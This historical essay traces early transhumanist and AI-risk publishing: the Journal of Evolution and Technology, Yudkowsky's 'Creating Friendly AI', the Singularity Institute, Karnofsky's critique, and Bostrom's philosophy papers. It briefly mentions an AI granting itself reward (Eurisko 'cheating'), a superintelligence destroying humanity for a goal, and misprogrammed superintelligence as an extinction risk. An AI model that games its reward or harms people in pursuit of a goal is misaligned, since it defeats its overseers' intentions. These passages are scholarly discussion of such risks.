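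The second of the early articles dealt most directly with the singularity, and it gave reasons to doubt that one was near. In it, Hanson distinguished two modes of economic growth. In the slow mode, people's preference for spending now limits investment. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits it. Historical trends suggested that the economy might switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. A new technology could bring the switch forward only if it greatly raised the return on the worst project that investors expected to fund. Even a brilliant invention would not do that if it were confined to one industry, so the technology would have to improve almost every form of capital.

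The journal's third article, a survey of attitudes to cryonics, appeared in December 1998, according to the contents page of the Journal of Evolution and Technology (2003), as the journal was by then called. Two more articles followed at the end of 1999, one on the political economy of very large space projects and one by Sandberg on the physics of "Jupiter brains", or planet-sized computers. The journal then published nothing for nineteen months.

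Bostrom (2001), in *WTA Update (27 February 2001)*, reported that the journal had received many submissions over the previous year but that all had failed peer review. Seven articles then appeared between July 2001 and September 2002, including Bostrom's "Existential Risks" and articles on cryonics, life inside a computer simulation and an artificial replacement for blood. The table classifies all the articles up to the end of 2004, mostly from their titles and on a generous reading.

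| Years | Articles | About machine intelligence | About human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–1999 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2001–2002 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2003 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moravec, Hanson and Sandberg wrote the three early articles on machine intelligence. Moravec's is about human-level machines, so only two of the five articles from the 1990s went beyond that level. The article counted for 2003 proposes a way to compare computers with people on open-ended tasks. "Existential Risks", from 2002, is the only one of the eighteen articles mainly about extinction.

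These numbers are too small to show that the journal was the field's main outlet. Bostrom, its co-founder, published his paper on superintelligence in a different journal. Hanson's paper on growth and machine intelligence stayed on his web page, perhaps because he could hardly accept his own paper while he was chief editor. Yudkowsky was on the WTA's board by January 2002 (Hughes, 2002, *WTA Officers and Membership*), but he is not among the journal's listed authors between 1998 and 2019.

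Citations to the journal's papers looked like those to any other journal. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, for example, lists Moravec's paper as a journal article. Papers with "superintelligence" in the title came later, when the Journal of Evolution and Technology printed several between 2012 and 2017, including Nicholas Agar's "Don't Worry about Superintelligence".

### Mark Walker's plan

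In early 2001 Mark Walker, a philosopher and research associate at Trinity College in the University of Toronto, became editor-in-chief. That March he set out his plans in a post to the mailing list, *Ruminations on the Journal of Transhumanism* (Walker, 2001). He wanted the journal to serve university academics, scientists and technologists, and thought it would probably fail if it was written for anyone else. He considered it the only part of the movement specifically intended to further academic research.

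Authors could take any position, but a paper on law would have to meet the usual standards of law journals, and a paper on engineering those of engineering journals. This rule is sensible for a paper that belongs mostly to one discipline, but less helpful for one like Bostrom's on superintelligence, where a neuroscientist and an engineer might each approve their own part while nobody judged the forecast.

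Walker also wanted book reviews, an encyclopedia modelled on the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and survey articles that would show specialists how their research related to transhumanism. He suggested the titles "Cosmology and Transhumanism" and "Economics and Transhumanism". James Hughes, who later edited the journal, had agreed to look into a survey on bioethics. Walker thought even a student of medieval theology might contribute, since theologians had long discussed God as an intelligence far above the human one.

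Little of what Walker proposed happened quickly. The contents list has no book review before April 2005 and no survey with the kind of title he had in mind. His journal did publish more articles, and on a wider range of subjects. The six from 2003 include papers on law, athletes and religious opposition to cloning. The journal also moved further from machine intelligence, the subject of most of its first five articles.

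### The trouble with the word "transhumanism"

On 19 July 2001, Walker (2001) announced that the journal was now called the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. When a member of the list congratulated him on a media-savvy decision, Walker replied that public relations had been the reason for the change. He had started the process, and the board had chosen one of Bostrom's suggestions.

Walker had recently given two or so papers on transhumanist subjects at the congress of the Canadian Philosophical Association, in which he avoided the word "transhumanist". People talked to him about the ideas afterwards. When he used the word in private, it was "a real conversation stopper". A friend at the University of Toronto had asked him whether transhumanists dress in women's clothing. Walker believed that many academics found the name flaky.

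He asked the list for a synonym that sounded less "new-agey". Yudkowsky sent nine suggestions within half an hour, including "Ultratechnology", "Future shock" and "Recursively self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

This account rests on one man's memory of a few conversations, so it cannot show how common the reaction was. But it is the most direct evidence known of how philosophers received these ideas, and it separates the ideas from the label, because the same people were willing to discuss the subject until they learned what Walker called it. They may have been prejudiced against an unfamiliar word. They may also have concluded that he belonged to a movement and had come to recruit them, which would be a fair reason for more caution, since the WTA promoted transhumanism as well as studying it.

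At least one university group used the transhumanist label. Hughes (2002), in *WTA NEWS September 22, 2002*, reported that a working group at Yale, co-chaired by Bostrom, had transhumanism in its name. Bostrom was teaching a course there that autumn, but its title, "The Ethics and Policy of New Technologies", did not use the word. Transhumanism was also attracting opponents. In September 2002, *National Review*, an American conservative magazine, ran an essay calling transhumanists the next great threat to human dignity.

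Three years after setting out to make transhumanism a mainstream discipline, the WTA had removed the word from its academic journal's title but kept it in its own name.

### Errors in the official history

According to the journal's own account, the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank founded in 2004, took control that November and changed the name to the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Walker's posts show that the name changed more than three years earlier, and the WTA's newsletter of September 2002 already uses the new name.

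The journal's change of name has probably been confused with its change of publisher. Russell Blackford, who became editor in January 2008, wrote in *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology* (2014) that the journal began under its old name with the WTA and moved to the IEET in November 2004. He did not say when the name changed. Someone shortening an account like his could easily assume that the journal was renamed when it moved.

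The official history also omits Walker's first term as editor. It lists the right five people, but in the order Bostrom, Hanson, Hughes, Blackford and, currently, Walker. Blackford named Walker among his four predecessors, between Hanson and Hughes, which agrees with the posts of 2001. Neither error matters much by itself, but anyone who relied on the official date would miss why the name changed, since the IEET had nothing to do with it.

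### Whether the review was strict enough

The official history puts the journal's overall acceptance rate at roughly 20 per cent but gives no yearly figures. If that rate held in the early period, twelve articles by the end of 2002 would imply about sixty submissions, or one a month. That is plausible for a small journal whose reviewers rejected every submission in 2000. In IEET's *Celebrating our past, imagining our future* (2008), Blackford wrote that most submissions still fell short of the required standard.

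However, a journal's acceptance rate depends on the quality of submissions as well as on its standards. A journal that receives mostly hopeless manuscripts can reject four fifths of them and still publish weak ones.

The more serious worry is that the editors, reviewers and authors were largely the same people. Hanson, Sandberg, Hughes, Bostrom and Walker wrote six of the first twelve articles, and each of them either edited the journal at some point or sat on the WTA's board in January 2002. Walker's article appeared while he was editor. New journals often depend on their founders for material, and nothing indicates that these authors reviewed their own work. But a reviewer who shares an author's hopes for technology may check the arithmetic without asking whether the question makes sense, and in the one case where a review is visible, the arithmetic was wrong too.

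Blackford answered that the journal's standards of scholarship and peer review resembled those of established academic journals, but that it was more willing to print work others might consider too radical or speculative. He said it also published serious critics of transhumanism, and its contents support him. Agar, for example, opposed radical enhancement and wrote for the journal several times. Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, mentions publishing a critique of transhumanism's "implausibly utopian" side in the journal, while giving transhumanists most of the credit for the growing literature on existential risk. Blackford also argued that letting radical authors develop their ideas rigorously would give both admirers and critics the strongest version to examine.

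That is a good reason to have such a journal, but most of the critics he could point to arrived after 2004. In its first years the journal depended on the people who answered Hanson's advertisement. In 2008, ten years after the first volume, Blackford admitted to "teething troubles" in getting referees' reports. The early reviewers probably kept out a good deal of poor work but rarely tested the assumptions they shared with the authors.

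There is also little evidence of how widely the articles were read or cited. Blackford said they were frequently cited but gave no numbers, and the official history includes no citation count or indexing service. PhilPapers, an online bibliography of philosophy, lists Blackford's 2008 editorial, and Oxford's repository marks Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanism as peer reviewed. Such records help readers find an article but don't show how strictly anyone reviewed it.

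The journal still exists, as the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, and Walker is again its editor-in-chief. It invites papers that mainstream journals avoid as too speculative, radical or interdisciplinary. Its statement of purpose refers to the ethics of emerging and transformative technologies but does not use the word "transhumanism".

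## Eliezer Yudkowsky's web essays and the Singularity Institute's papers

In the 1990s Yudkowsky published in outlets less formal than even a small transhumanist journal. He had no university, degree or editor, so he put his work on his own web pages and told the Extropians list about it. On 18 November 1996, aged seventeen, he announced in *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996) two pages "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth". One was a guide to enhancing human intelligence. The other, "Staring into the Singularity", tried to convey how incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be, and urged readers to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

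Yudkowsky had come across the idea in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading there that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. He published the essay a few months later.

### The speed-doubling argument

The essay opens with the argument that Chalmers later quoted, in which machines take over chip design and the shrinking doubling times add up to four years. Yudkowsky starts from the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years, then revises it to every two years of work, and finally to every two *subjective* years of work, meaning years as the designer experiences them.

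After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. Ten doublings make the machines 1,024 times faster and leave about a day and a half of the four years for all later doublings. The four-year total assumes that the machines move to faster chips only after each full doubling. If they upgraded continuously, the limit would come after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on each doubling taking the same amount of work as the one before. If the work grows, the result changes:

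| Work needed for each doubling | Length of successive doublings, in years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 4 years |
| Half as much again as the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | 8 years |
| Twice as much as the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | No limit |

In the last case, the machines' extra speed only just offsets the growing difficulty, so progress continues at the old rate. The argument also assumes that only thinking takes time. If building and testing each new chip took six months however fast the designers thought, no doubling could take less than six months. Speed would still grow very quickly, but it would never become infinite.

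Hanson saw the gap before Yudkowsky announced the essay. Yudkowsky had posted the argument to the Extropians list, and on 17 November Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that showing that power doubles every two subjective years would take a more detailed argument. Another member answered the first objection that evening, pointing out that the machines start with human intelligence by assumption, so speed alone is enough from then on. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the second objection. The next morning Eugene Leitl denied that computer power was still doubling every two years, on the grounds that memory speed was hardly rising.

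Yudkowsky later accepted part of Hanson's point. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he considered what would happen if Intel's engineers had much faster or slower computers on their desks, and guessed that the doubling time might change from eighteen months to seventeen or nineteen. He thought computing power was not what limited their research. This suggests that chip design involves a good deal besides computation, and that machines would have to speed up all of it. It doesn't refute the essay, in which the designers themselves run on the faster chips.

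### The date of 2021

Yudkowsky told readers to plug in current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and said that the numbers "match in: 2021". Chalmers took this as the predicted date of the singularity, but it was probably when Yudkowsky expected computers to match the brain. The evidence is an email he sent ten days after the announcement to a stranger whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology. In that email, *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and current computers at 10¹², with a doubling every eighteen months. Closing that gap requires 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, which gives late 2021. The shrinking series then adds three years (twice the first interval of eighteen months), and he gave the date of the singularity as about 2025.

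As a hardware forecast, this held up about as well as Bostrom's. But the series starts only when machines can do the work of human researchers, which takes more than fast hardware.

In the same email he called his arguments "totally implausible". He wrote that they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. Nine years later, the blogger Papworth (2005) made the first point as a joke in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, which set the essay's opening lines beside a calculation that Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

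Readers cannot be sure what *Staring into the Singularity* said in 1996. A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy older than one updated in 2000, and a link collection dates version 1.2.5 (Yudkowsky, 2001) to 27 May 2001. On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced in or before 2002 "completely obsolete" and says the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

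The essay did reach at least one influential academic, Chalmers, who first encountered the term "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. That was also where he first saw the speed argument combined with the intelligence explosion. The idea that all of human history might converge to a single point fascinated him. Sandberg, who linked to the essay from his *Transhuman Page*, was less enthusiastic, calling it "dramatic, original and somewhat irritating".

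### From essays to technical documents

Yudkowsky soon turned from predicting a superintelligence to designing one. On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE*, shared a temporary version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" with the Extropians list. It was 210 kilobytes long and about half complete. He wanted it ready for a "Singularity Colloquium", presumably the debate that Hanson was trying to organise on the list that month. Yudkowsky said More had prompted the work by questioning whether human-level AI would lead to anything beyond human level. He had begun a reply, then realised that it needed its own page.

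The document is about "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. The table of contents includes "domdules", short for domain modules, and "RNUI", for representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. One of the document's alternative titles was "Applied Theology 101". Yudkowsky opens a companion page, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), by saying he regrets having written it for people already familiar with the issues.

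A second version followed in May 2000. Yudkowsky (2000) announced it in *SITE* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" and asked readers to tell their friends. A year later he split the project into two documents, one on designing a general intelligence and the other on making it benevolent. The second, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), is the more important.

"Creating Friendly AI" resembles software documentation more than a journal article. Its version history lists the file's size, which grew from 187 kilobytes in January 2001 to 909 in June, and describes some changes as "bugfixes". A later typeset edition runs to about 280 pages, including more than 40 pages of glossary. Readers need the glossary because the text is full of terms such as "subgoal stomp", "wisdom tournament" and "Sysop", and uses the pronoun "ve" for the AI. Endorsements from Goertzel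 and Drexler appear above the preface.

The typeset edition lists only twenty references, even after a revision that added work from 2002. Six are fiction, including a Terry Pratchett novel, and just one, Douglas Lenat's 1983 article on his program Eurisko, comes from an AI journal. A referee would have objected to this, partly because without references a specialist cannot easily tell which ideas are new or which ones other researchers have already tried.

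### What "Creating Friendly AI" argues

Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as AI that can make plans for the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He assumed that an AI able to make such plans might become vastly more intelligent than its makers within weeks or hours, so a safety measure that worked only while the AI was stupid, misinformed or locked up would eventually fail.

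Yudkowsky justified this assumption partly by an analogy with a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. In the same way, a forecaster may reasonably expect AI to improve slowly, while a designer should prepare for it to improve very fast. This distinction lets a sceptic about the intelligence explosion still take the design problem seriously. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he considered the rapid scenario the most likely.

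He then divided the problem into three parts. "Content" is what the AI needs to make a particular decision correctly, "acquisition" is its ability to learn such things, and "structure" is what makes it want to learn them. His main claim is that structure is the part unique to Friendly AI, and that listing prohibitions without it is worse than useless. Programmers will almost certainly make mistakes about what is good. Each mistake is a small risk if the AI wants to find and correct it, but an AI that merely follows the rules it was given will preserve those mistakes.

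Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should treat its goals as uncertain guesses about something outside itself, and its programmers' statements as evidence about what that something is. The AI would then have a reason to welcome correction, since a correction would give it information about what it is trying to achieve.

Sceptics imagined an AI that destroys humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, much like the calculating machine in Bostrom's 2002 paper. Yudkowsky answered that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it can tell that the AI has done wrong. People make that judgment with some kind of mental machinery, and he hoped that an AI that fully understood the machinery might make the same judgment.

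In December 1996, during an argument about worshipping the singularity, Yudkowsky assured the Extropians list that "the Powers will be ethical". He thought that any superintelligence would discover whatever objective meaning life has, and that building in laws of robotics might backfire. Bostrom told him in 1998 that understanding a judgment and caring about it are different things, and by 2001 Yudkowsky had accepted this. He still opposed such laws, but he no longer expected a superintelligence to be ethical automatically, and had concluded that someone would have to design its ethics.

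The separation of content from structure is the best idea in the document. It explains why even a very long list of rules would not be enough, and it plans for human error as a certainty. The weakness is in the first step, because designers must somehow point an AI at the right external thing before it can learn about it. An AI that takes "what the programmers want" to mean "what the programmers type" will learn the wrong thing. Yudkowsky wrote many pages about this difficulty but did not produce an algorithm, a proof or a working program. Weld and Etzioni had solved a far smaller problem in 1994, but reviewers could check their solution.

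Bostrom had argued in 1997 that a machine able to rewrite itself might switch on its own reward. Yudkowsky had one piece of evidence for this from real software. According to his glossary, a version of the problem had already occurred in Eurisko, where part of the program "cheats" by assigning itself value.

### SL4 and the founding of the institute

By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a smaller audience than the Extropians list. In April he launched a mailing list called Singularitarians, reporting a repeated complaint that the extropians did not talk enough about practical matters and what to do now (Yudkowsky, 1999, *LIST*). The first message on SL4, the list that lasted, went out on 6 February 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly.

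Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described the moderated SL4 list as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, where members preferred advanced subjects to going over the basics again. This focus dealt with Hanson's old complaint that nobody would stick to one question, but it also made the list unsuitable for newcomers who doubted the basics, as an outside referee might have.

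Yudkowsky had meanwhile proposed a non-profit institute in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). He set 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI, and preferred 2005. He did not think these dates the most likely, but chose them because he feared that nanotechnological weapons might destroy humanity if AI came later. The institute would begin with one or two full-time developers, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would fund it. He wrote that he did not intend the plan as speculation and would spend his life carrying it out.

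The plan's section on spreading the idea names Internet tycoons, open-source programmers, science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired* as people to win over. Yudkowsky also worries there about how politicians, televangelists and truck drivers will react. He does not mention philosophers or academic AI researchers among these audiences. He was trying to get something built, and probably saw no need to persuade them first.

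On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It soon dropped the planned open-source approach in favour of a private research team. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, Yudkowsky announced that donations were now tax-deductible and that the Singularity Institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects.

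On 19 April 2001, the day after a draft of "Creating Friendly AI" began to circulate among transhumanists, *Wired* published "Making HAL Your Pal", a profile of Yudkowsky (McCullagh 2001). Yudkowsky complained on the Extropians list that he would now have to face a stage of "skeptical incredulity" with the outside world. He got little sympathy. Leitl sided with an anonymous critic who had called the work worthless speculation and asked for running code. Adrian Tymes, who had once offered to help program part of the plan, agreed. These readers already took superintelligence seriously, but they wanted a demonstration, which a peer-reviewed article would not have given them either.

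### The argument over journals

The institute's supporters were arguing about academic publishing by 2011, mostly on LessWrong, a discussion site the institute hosted. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director late that year, wrote posts about how its researchers could publish in mainstream journals. Some readers replied that journals were slow and a poor use of the staff's time.

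There was a good case for publishing in journals. A computer science professor had no reason to learn Yudkowsky's vocabulary on the chance that it would prove worthwhile, but might read an article in a journal that colleagues trusted. Referees would have made the institute's writers define their terms and find out what others had done. Without journal publication to go by, outsiders judged Yudkowsky personally. John Horgan introduced an interview with him in Scientific American by listing him and a geneticist who believes in the resurrection among smart people whose beliefs Horgan found preposterous.

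The other side could point to Yudkowsky's own experience. He wrote a chapter on general intelligence for a scholarly collection in 2002, but it didn't appear until 2007, and by then he had given up on the theory as a way to build an AI. He had taken "Creating Friendly AI" from an early draft to version 1.0 in five months. A journal would normally have been faster than the collection, though still much slower than a web page. A staff of a few people who expected superintelligence within decades could reasonably ask whether they had better uses for the months spent formatting manuscripts and answering referees. Chalmers's case also suggests that an interested academic could find the ideas without a journal.

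But Chalmers then published nothing on the subject for thirteen years. When he did, his journal article drew 26 replies, including nine from academic philosophers and eight from AI researchers, by his own count, though his fame helped. The institute could make its ideas available by publishing them on the web, but if it wanted people who did not already agree with it to check them, it needed to publish where those people would feel obliged to reply.

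Members also tried to combine the two approaches. The LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* outlines a jointly written article, links to the submission guidelines of the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, and includes a reading list full of LessWrong posts. In December 2011 Muehlhauser posted part of a scholarly draft on the site under the title *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*. It opened with the claim that humans may create human-level AI in this century. A reader called lessdazed objected that the opening sentence "says so little" and wanted AI defined where the term first appears.

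### Holden Karnofsky's critique

The institute's most important outside review came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded. GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but it did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

Karnofsky explained why in May 2012, in a post called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He argued that an AI built to maximise some formal definition of friendliness would be extremely dangerous, since any error in the definition could be fatal. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of system, a "tool" that works out possible answers and shows them to people, much as a mapping program suggests a route without driving the car. He also criticised the organisation because few impressive people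 had endorsed its arguments and it had passed up chances to test its confidence in its own reasoning against some objective achievement, such as publishing good journal articles.

Yudkowsky answered the technical part. He argued that a tool that plans for a whole society must search through an immense number of plans and needs some criterion for choosing the few it displays. People may also be unable to tell whether a complicated plan is safe by reading it. This is a strong reply to the claim that tools are safe by nature, though it leaves open whether they are safer than a system that acts by itself. Muehlhauser responded to the criticisms of the organisation. He conceded many of them and said that the institute had begun to improve.

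Karnofsky had posted the critique on LessWrong, the institute's own site, where it was for a time the most popular post ever. That counts in the site's favour, because its readers rewarded a severe, careful attack on an organisation many of them supported. But authors could still ignore a popular post criticising their work, and the institute probably took Karnofsky's seriously in part because he influenced donors.

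The institute moved towards technical research, and in 2013 it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That October Karnofsky questioned its staff again, as Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* records. Muehlhauser told him that the mathematician Paul Christiano had been developing a result from one of the institute's workshops, had just given a talk on it at Harvard, and was writing it up for a journal. Karnofsky wanted to know whether such work was likely to have a direct impact. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, had given the institute more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

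### Two chapters from Oxford University Press

Yudkowsky had published scholarly book chapters before this argument began. Besides the delayed chapter of 2007, he wrote two for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). The first applies psychologists' research on errors of judgment to disasters. In one of its examples, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so the number of birds hardly affected what they would pay. Yudkowsky warned that people may respond to the deaths of billions in the same way.

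The second, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", returns to the subject of "Creating Friendly AI" with far less of his own terminology and much more cognitive science. He argued that an AI might increase in intelligence extremely fast, and that readers should not assume it would have human motives. He also argued that designers might fail either by choosing the wrong goal or by choosing a good one and building a system that does not pursue it. He illustrated the latter with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the photographs with tanks had all been taken in cloudy weather.

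Both chapters have conventional references, and a philosopher could cite them without embarrassment. Yudkowsky still had no degree or university post, but he knew one of the book's two editors, Bostrom, who had argued with him on the Extropians mailing list ten years earlier.

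## What the established journals printed, and where "Existential Risks" appeared

Bostrom had been publishing in leading philosophy journals for nine years by 2008, when he co-edited the book containing Yudkowsky's two chapters. His record lets us compare where one author's papers on different subjects appeared. His curriculum vitae lists sixteen journal papers from 1998 to 2003. Eight concern the simulation argument or "observation selection effects", the ways evidence can mislead because somebody has to exist to observe it. They appeared in journals such as *Mind*, *Synthese*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophical Quarterly*. Three more concern machine intelligence: the 1998 forecast, an article in *Futures*, and a reply to its critics. None of these three appeared in a philosophy journal at the time.

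### The doomsday argument in *Mind*

According to Carter and Leslie's doomsday argument, early extinction is more probable than people had thought, given how early people living today come in the order of human births. At least a dozen writers objected to the argument in the 1990s. Korb and Oliver (1998) published one objection, *A refutation of the Doomsday Argument*, in the April issue of *Mind*. The next year, the journal printed a reply by Bostrom, who was still a doctoral student.

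In *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, Bostrom sorted Korb and Oliver's remarks into five objections and tried to show that each fails. In one, they imagine a species of exactly 1,000 individuals, each of whom bets that the total will be no more than twice their own birth number. The last 501 win and the first 499 lose, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Bostrom replied that this is the riskiest bet the argument supports at even odds. If everyone bets on three times their own number instead, 667 win, and if they bet on thirty times, 967 win.

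Korb and Oliver also said that the argument, applied to the minutes of a reader's life, would predict that the reader will die before finishing their article. Bostrom answers partly with a short calculation, in which he assumes that there are a million small civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million large ones of 200 trillion each, and that humanity is equally likely to be either sort.

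1. A large civilisation contains a thousand times as many people, so finding oneself human favours a large humanity by 1,000 to 1.
2. Finding oneself among the first 200 billion humans is certain if humanity is small and has a chance of one in a thousand if it is large.
3. The two factors cancel, and the odds are even again.

The doomsday argument therefore works only if there are no such outsiders. The minutes of everyone else's lives are all outsiders to the minutes of a reader's own life.

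Anyone who knows Bayes' theorem can check this. A similar check reveals a mistake elsewhere in the web draft. Bostrom says that in one of Korb and Oliver's examples the argument cuts the expected number of humans from 994 billion to 562 billion, or by 43 per cent. For someone who already knows that 60 billion people have lived, the first figure should be 1,054 billion, so the cut is 47 per cent. The mistake made his case look slightly weaker than it was, though it may not appear in the printed version.

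Bostrom claimed only that these objections fail, not that the argument is sound, and he called for more work on what, if anything, is wrong with it. Referees could accept that without believing humanity was in danger. Even Leslie, the argument's main defender, gave humanity a 70 per cent chance of colonising the galaxy. The same issue included Korb and Oliver's three-page *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument is alive and kicking'* (1999).

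The debate then turned to the premise that people should reason as if they were random samples from all observers. Bostrom (2001) defended this premise in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe* but explored some of its apparently absurd consequences. In one story, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. That would make them extraordinarily early humans, which is very unlikely for random samples, so they should be almost certain that Eve will not conceive. By the same reasoning, if Adam firmly resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past the cave, he can apparently expect a deer to appear.

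The physicist Ken Olum offered another objection to the doomsday argument in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. He held that a person's existence is evidence that there are many observers, which cancels the doomsday effect much as the outsiders do. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) replied in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption* that Olum's defence of this idea fails, but that the doomsday argument is inconclusive anyway. *Philosophical Quarterly* printed both papers, whereas Good and Solomonoff had waited decades for replies of this kind.

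### The simulation argument

In April 2003 *Philosophical Quarterly* also printed something stranger than anything in Bostrom's papers on superintelligence. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, supposed that technologically mature civilisations could run detailed simulations of their ancestors, with conscious people inside. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that survive to maturity, *i* the fraction of those that care to run such simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. Then:

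share of people living in simulations = *piN* / (*piN* + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand matures, one in a thousand of those is interested in running simulations, and each of these runs a billion, then *piN* is 1,000 and 99.9 per cent of people live in simulations. Since *N* could be enormous, Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true, though he did not claim to know which: almost no civilisations reach maturity, almost no mature ones run such simulations, or almost everyone with human-type experiences lives in one.

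The article contains a lot of futurism, including a computer with the mass of a large planet that performs 10⁴² operations per second. In the printed version, which the journal titled *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, a footnote cites popular books by Drexler and Kurzweil along with Bostrom's own 1998 forecast. So the referees tolerated the same literature that philosophers were ignoring. They could do so because the article's conclusion does not depend on any date, whereas the 1998 paper's conclusion was a date. Bostrom pointed out that the argument works equally well for someone who thinks technological maturity is hundreds of thousands of years away.

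He also openly assumed that a suitable program could be conscious, a premise philosophers of mind had debated for decades. He explained why someone who rejects the doomsday argument need not reject the simulation argument. The doomsday argument requires people to reason as if they were random members of the species even though they know roughly when they live, whereas the simulation argument applies only where people have no information about which group they belong to.

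Peer review missed an error in the formula, which assumes that civilisations that run simulations have about as many people, before they mature, as civilisations that don't. Suppose half of all civilisations contain 100 billion people each and go on to run 1,000 simulations of their history, while the other half contain a million times as many people and then die out. The formula puts 99.8 per cent of people in simulations, but the true share is about 0.1 per cent. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a correction in the journal *Analysis* in 2011, eight years after the formula appeared. The formula was precise enough for someone to find the error and fix it, which would not have been possible with the fifteen-year guess about software.

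Bostrom had a first version of the simulation argument in May 2001. That September, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a small transhumanist journal, published Hanson's follow-up, "How to Live in a Simulation", which advises people who take the possibility seriously. *Philosophical Quarterly* printed Bostrom's argument nineteen months later.

### "Existential Risks", from a talk to a journal

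In April 2001 Bostrom spoke about human extinction to a special-interest group at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto, then put an expanded text online. In a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked for comments and wondered whether the text might become a white paper for the institute. He did not mention a journal. "Existential Risks" appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002.

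Bostrom was already working within academia when "Existential Risks" appeared. He was a lecturer at Yale, and the journal's copy gives his address in the philosophy department. In the acknowledgements, he thanks "several anonymous referees", Leslie, Hanson, Gubrud and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, and mentions discussions with the philosophers Peter Singer and Keith DeRose. Oxford's repository marks the article as peer reviewed.

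Bostrom begins by sorting risks according to how many people they affect (one person, a group or everyone) and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are the global, terminal ones. He then divides them into four classes, with names inspired partly by T. S. Eliot:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster.
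- **Crunches:** people survive but can never become "posthuman", meaning greatly enhanced by technology.
- **Shrieks:** a posthuman world arises but realises only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things that people value.

He listed the bangs roughly in order of probability, an ordering he called a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation in which humanity is living, and badly programmed superintelligence. Asteroids came near the bottom. The classes overlap, since badly programmed superintelligence also appears among the shrieks. Nobody can identify a shriek without first deciding what is desirable.

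Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion and wrote that he had no room to explain it in detail. A referee could object to the number but had no derivation to check. He added that the subject would deserve serious attention even at 1 per cent, so the case for research doesn't depend on the higher figure.

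The thirty-page paper also covers engineered viruses, particle accelerators, climate and the psychology of risk. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, and defends attacking a sovereign country, as a last resort, to stop it building self-replicating weapons. In an appendix on how evolution might eliminate everything people value, he describes his eleven-step argument as "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". It would probably have been hard to find three specialists who could referee all this, and an editor of *Mind* seems unlikely to have tried.

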